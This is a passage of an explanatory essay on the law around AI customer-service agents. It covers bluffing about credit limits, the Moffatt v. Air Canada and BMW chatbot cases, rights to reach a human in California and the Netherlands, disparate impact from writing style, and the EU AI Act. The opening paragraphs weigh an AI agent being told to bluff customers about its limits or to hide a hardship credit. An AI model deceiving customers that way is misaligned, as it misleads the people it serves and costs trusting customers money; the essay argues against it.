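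An agent can avoid that expense by refusing to discuss its limit, but only if it always refuses. If it says "that's the limit" when this is true and "I can't discuss that" when it isn't, customers will learn that the second answer means the agent can offer more.

The case against bluffing is stronger when the firm caused the problem. Lee wanted a lamp on Friday and never agreed to bargain over the delay. Lee would probably take "the best I can do" literally, while Morgan would treat it as an opening offer, so the bluff would cost the more trusting customer money. In the refund-denial experiments, false claims also succeeded far more often with trusting customers. An AI agent told to bluff would also do so with every customer, whereas a human employee might hesitate to repeat the bluff.

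Concealing an exception is easier to defend than lying about it, because advertising a hardship credit invites false claims. But if the credit is secret, honest customers who don't think to ask will miss out, unless the shop asks everyone the same questions about how the delay affected them, without saying which answer earns the $20.

EU consumer law forbids traders to mislead customers about their rights, including the right to a refund, even after the sale. US federal law forbids deception that would matter to a reasonable consumer's decisions. A false denial of the $6 is therefore the clearest legal risk. A false claim about the most the agent can give as goodwill could also be unlawful, but it would be harder for the customer to prove because the limit appears only in the shop's instructions.

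### When a chatbot's offer binds the company

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page stating that the policy didn't apply after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the difference, but Air Canada refused.

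In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. It understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

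In 2026, a Toronto BMW dealership quickly revoked its chatbot's offer to buy a BMW X3 from Zack Giacomelli for enough to pay off the loan on it (Hughes, 2026, *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*). According to UCDA, a car dealers' trade body, the chatbot offered $27,162.79, and a salesperson then called the figure an AI error and offered $20,000. Carscoops reports that Giacomelli hadn't known he was dealing with AI.

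Whether the dealer had to pay depends on Giacomelli's reply. In general, a party can withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, and a counteroffer counts as a rejection. UCDA argues that no contract existed because Giacomelli had asked for more, though it represents dealers and so has an interest in that reading. Carscoops says the two sides had agreed. The dealer honoured the original offer after CBC News took up the story, as the Miami Herald's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* also reports, so no court had to decide.

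Moffatt didn't need a contract for the reduced fare because the claim was based on bad information that led to a loss. Giacomelli had an offer but may have had no loss beyond disappointment. A refund agent can create either problem. If it wrongly tells Lee that a return window is 60 days and Lee misses the real deadline, Lee's case resembles Moffatt's. If it offers Morgan a $20 credit and Morgan accepts, the shop has probably made a binding promise, at least if Morgan gives up a claim in exchange.

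Haggling can therefore weaken a customer's legal position. In the simulations by Ng and colleagues, the airline lounge customer demanded the full $399 and so, under the counteroffer rule, probably lost any right to the $300 offer. Courts are also reluctant to enforce an offer that the customer must have known was a mistake, so someone who talks an agent into a $5,000 credit for a late lamp would probably get nothing.

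These rules favour customers who keep screenshots, accept offers promptly and clearly, and are willing to bring a claim. Publicity helped Giacomelli, but few people with a $20 dispute can expect to get any.

### The right to reach a person

From 1 January 2027, large companies in California must help customers get past a chatbot. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the statute, which the governor signed in September 2026. The Dutch consumer authority (ACM) and data protection authority (AP) published draft guidance on the same subject two months later.

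| | California | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Statute | Non-binding draft, open for comment until 11 January 2027 |
| Who it covers | Businesses with over $500 million in annual US revenue | Companies and public bodies that use chatbots |
| Access to a person | A good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes of a request, or to fix an appointment within one business day | Always a route to an employee, with an answer in a reasonable time |
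| Penalty | Up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one | None for ignoring the guidance itself |

California's duty applies during regular business hours. Once a customer reaches a person, the company must also try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable methods designed to comply, so one long wait doesn't prove a violation. Only public prosecutors can enforce the statute. It exempts consumer reporting agencies and hospitals' communications about care and billing.

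Customers can ask for a person in any commonly understood way, such as typing "agent", and don't have to sound angry. This is fairer to Lee than a handover triggered by frustration. But the statute doesn't require the person who answers to be able to grant a credit. If staff can grant more than the AI agent can, customers who know this will still gain more from asking for a person.

The Dutch regulators would go further in some cases, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026). They want a person to handle questions about illness, debt, death or divorce from the start, and they want the chatbot to hand the customer over to a person after failing to understand them a few times. These triggers depend mostly on the customer's situation rather than their mood, though the customer still has to disclose that situation. The regulators think it best to let people choose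 between the chatbot and an employee at the outset.

The draft's five principles also cover accurate information and access for people who struggle with reading, writing or digital services. Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026) reports that the regulators worry that problems may pile up for people in debt if they can't get a clear answer about a bill or benefit. Welingelichte Kringen reports that only one answer in ten was correct in research on chatbots run by Dutch municipalities.

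Although the guidance isn't binding, parts of it restate existing duties. Companies must give customers a phone number and an email address before concluding a contract online, and online platforms can't use automated tools as their only contact point. But Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* notes that EU consumers have no general right, across all sectors, to demand a human. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions, but only those with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as refusing someone housing benefit. Refusing Lee $20 almost certainly wouldn't qualify.

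### Could writing style count as discrimination?

Unequal treatment can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. Direct discrimination (disparate treatment in US law) means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination (disparate impact) means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

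A disparate-impact case usually has three steps. The claimant identifies a practice and shows that it disadvantages a group. The organisation then shows that the practice serves a legitimate aim. The claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the aim with less harm to the group.

British and EU law apply the idea of indirect discrimination to race and sex in most goods and services, so it could cover the lamp shop's credits. US federal law is much narrower:

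- **Shops.** The main federal law on race discrimination in contracts covers only intentional discrimination.
- **Housing.** The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.
- **Credit.** Federal rules have long recognised such claims and define a credit transaction broadly enough to include changes to an existing loan, which could take in waived late fees. In November 2025, however, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from these rules.
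- **Public benefits.** The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue federally funded programmes over unequal racial effects alone.

An executive order of April 2025 also told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. State laws may offer more protection.

Neither writing style nor education is a protected characteristic, so a claimant would have to connect the style to a group that the law protects. They could link African American English to race, second-language English to national origin, and frequent misspellings to dyslexia, which can qualify as a disability.

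The size of the gap would matter next. In 1978, US regulators adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that a group's success rate is suspect if it falls below four-fifths of the most successful group's. The rule doesn't cover refunds or discounts, but it gives a sense of scale. In Priest's tests, GPT-4o mini's payment rate for the high-school style was about 94 per cent of its rate for the college style. In the *τ-bench* tests with real people, speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded 78 per cent as often as speakers of standard American English. The second gap might support a claim, but the claimant would have to show that it was caused by the agent rather than by differences in what people asked for.

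An operator would find it hard to justify paying customers more for good grammar. It could argue that clear complaints are easier to verify, but a short form or Priest's cheap rewriting step would also make complaints clearer. A claimant could point to either as the less harmful alternative.

Discrimination law does little for people who lose by chance or because of unlucky wording, since no group has a claim if every group loses equally often. Other laws offer some protection. US lenders must give specific reasons when they reject a credit application, even if software made the decision, and courts in many countries can overturn irrational or unexplained decisions by public bodies.

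### Public benefits under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classes some systems as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are also high-risk, except those used to detect fraud.

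The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test accuracy, keep automatic logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. A public body must assess how such a system would affect fundamental rights before using it, and must tell applicants that it is using one. People can demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The logs could help an auditor find applicants who had the same facts but got different results, though the Act doesn't require anyone to make that comparison.

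The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities that already use such a system have until August 2030 unless its design changes significantly. But the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026, as NPO Radio 1's *AI-telefonist moet zich voortaan direct prijsgeven* reports, and it covers both the lamp shop's agent and the welfare office's.

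A welfare office may be able to avoid the high-risk rules by giving its agent a smaller role. The Act exempts a listed system if it does only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for someone else's assessment, as long as it poses no significant risk to people's rights and doesn't profile them. The office could argue that an agent that interviews applicants and fills in a form for a caseworker meets these conditions. But if the agent records one applicant's hardship in detail and leaves out another's because they mentioned it only briefly, the caseworker will be comparing unequal files.
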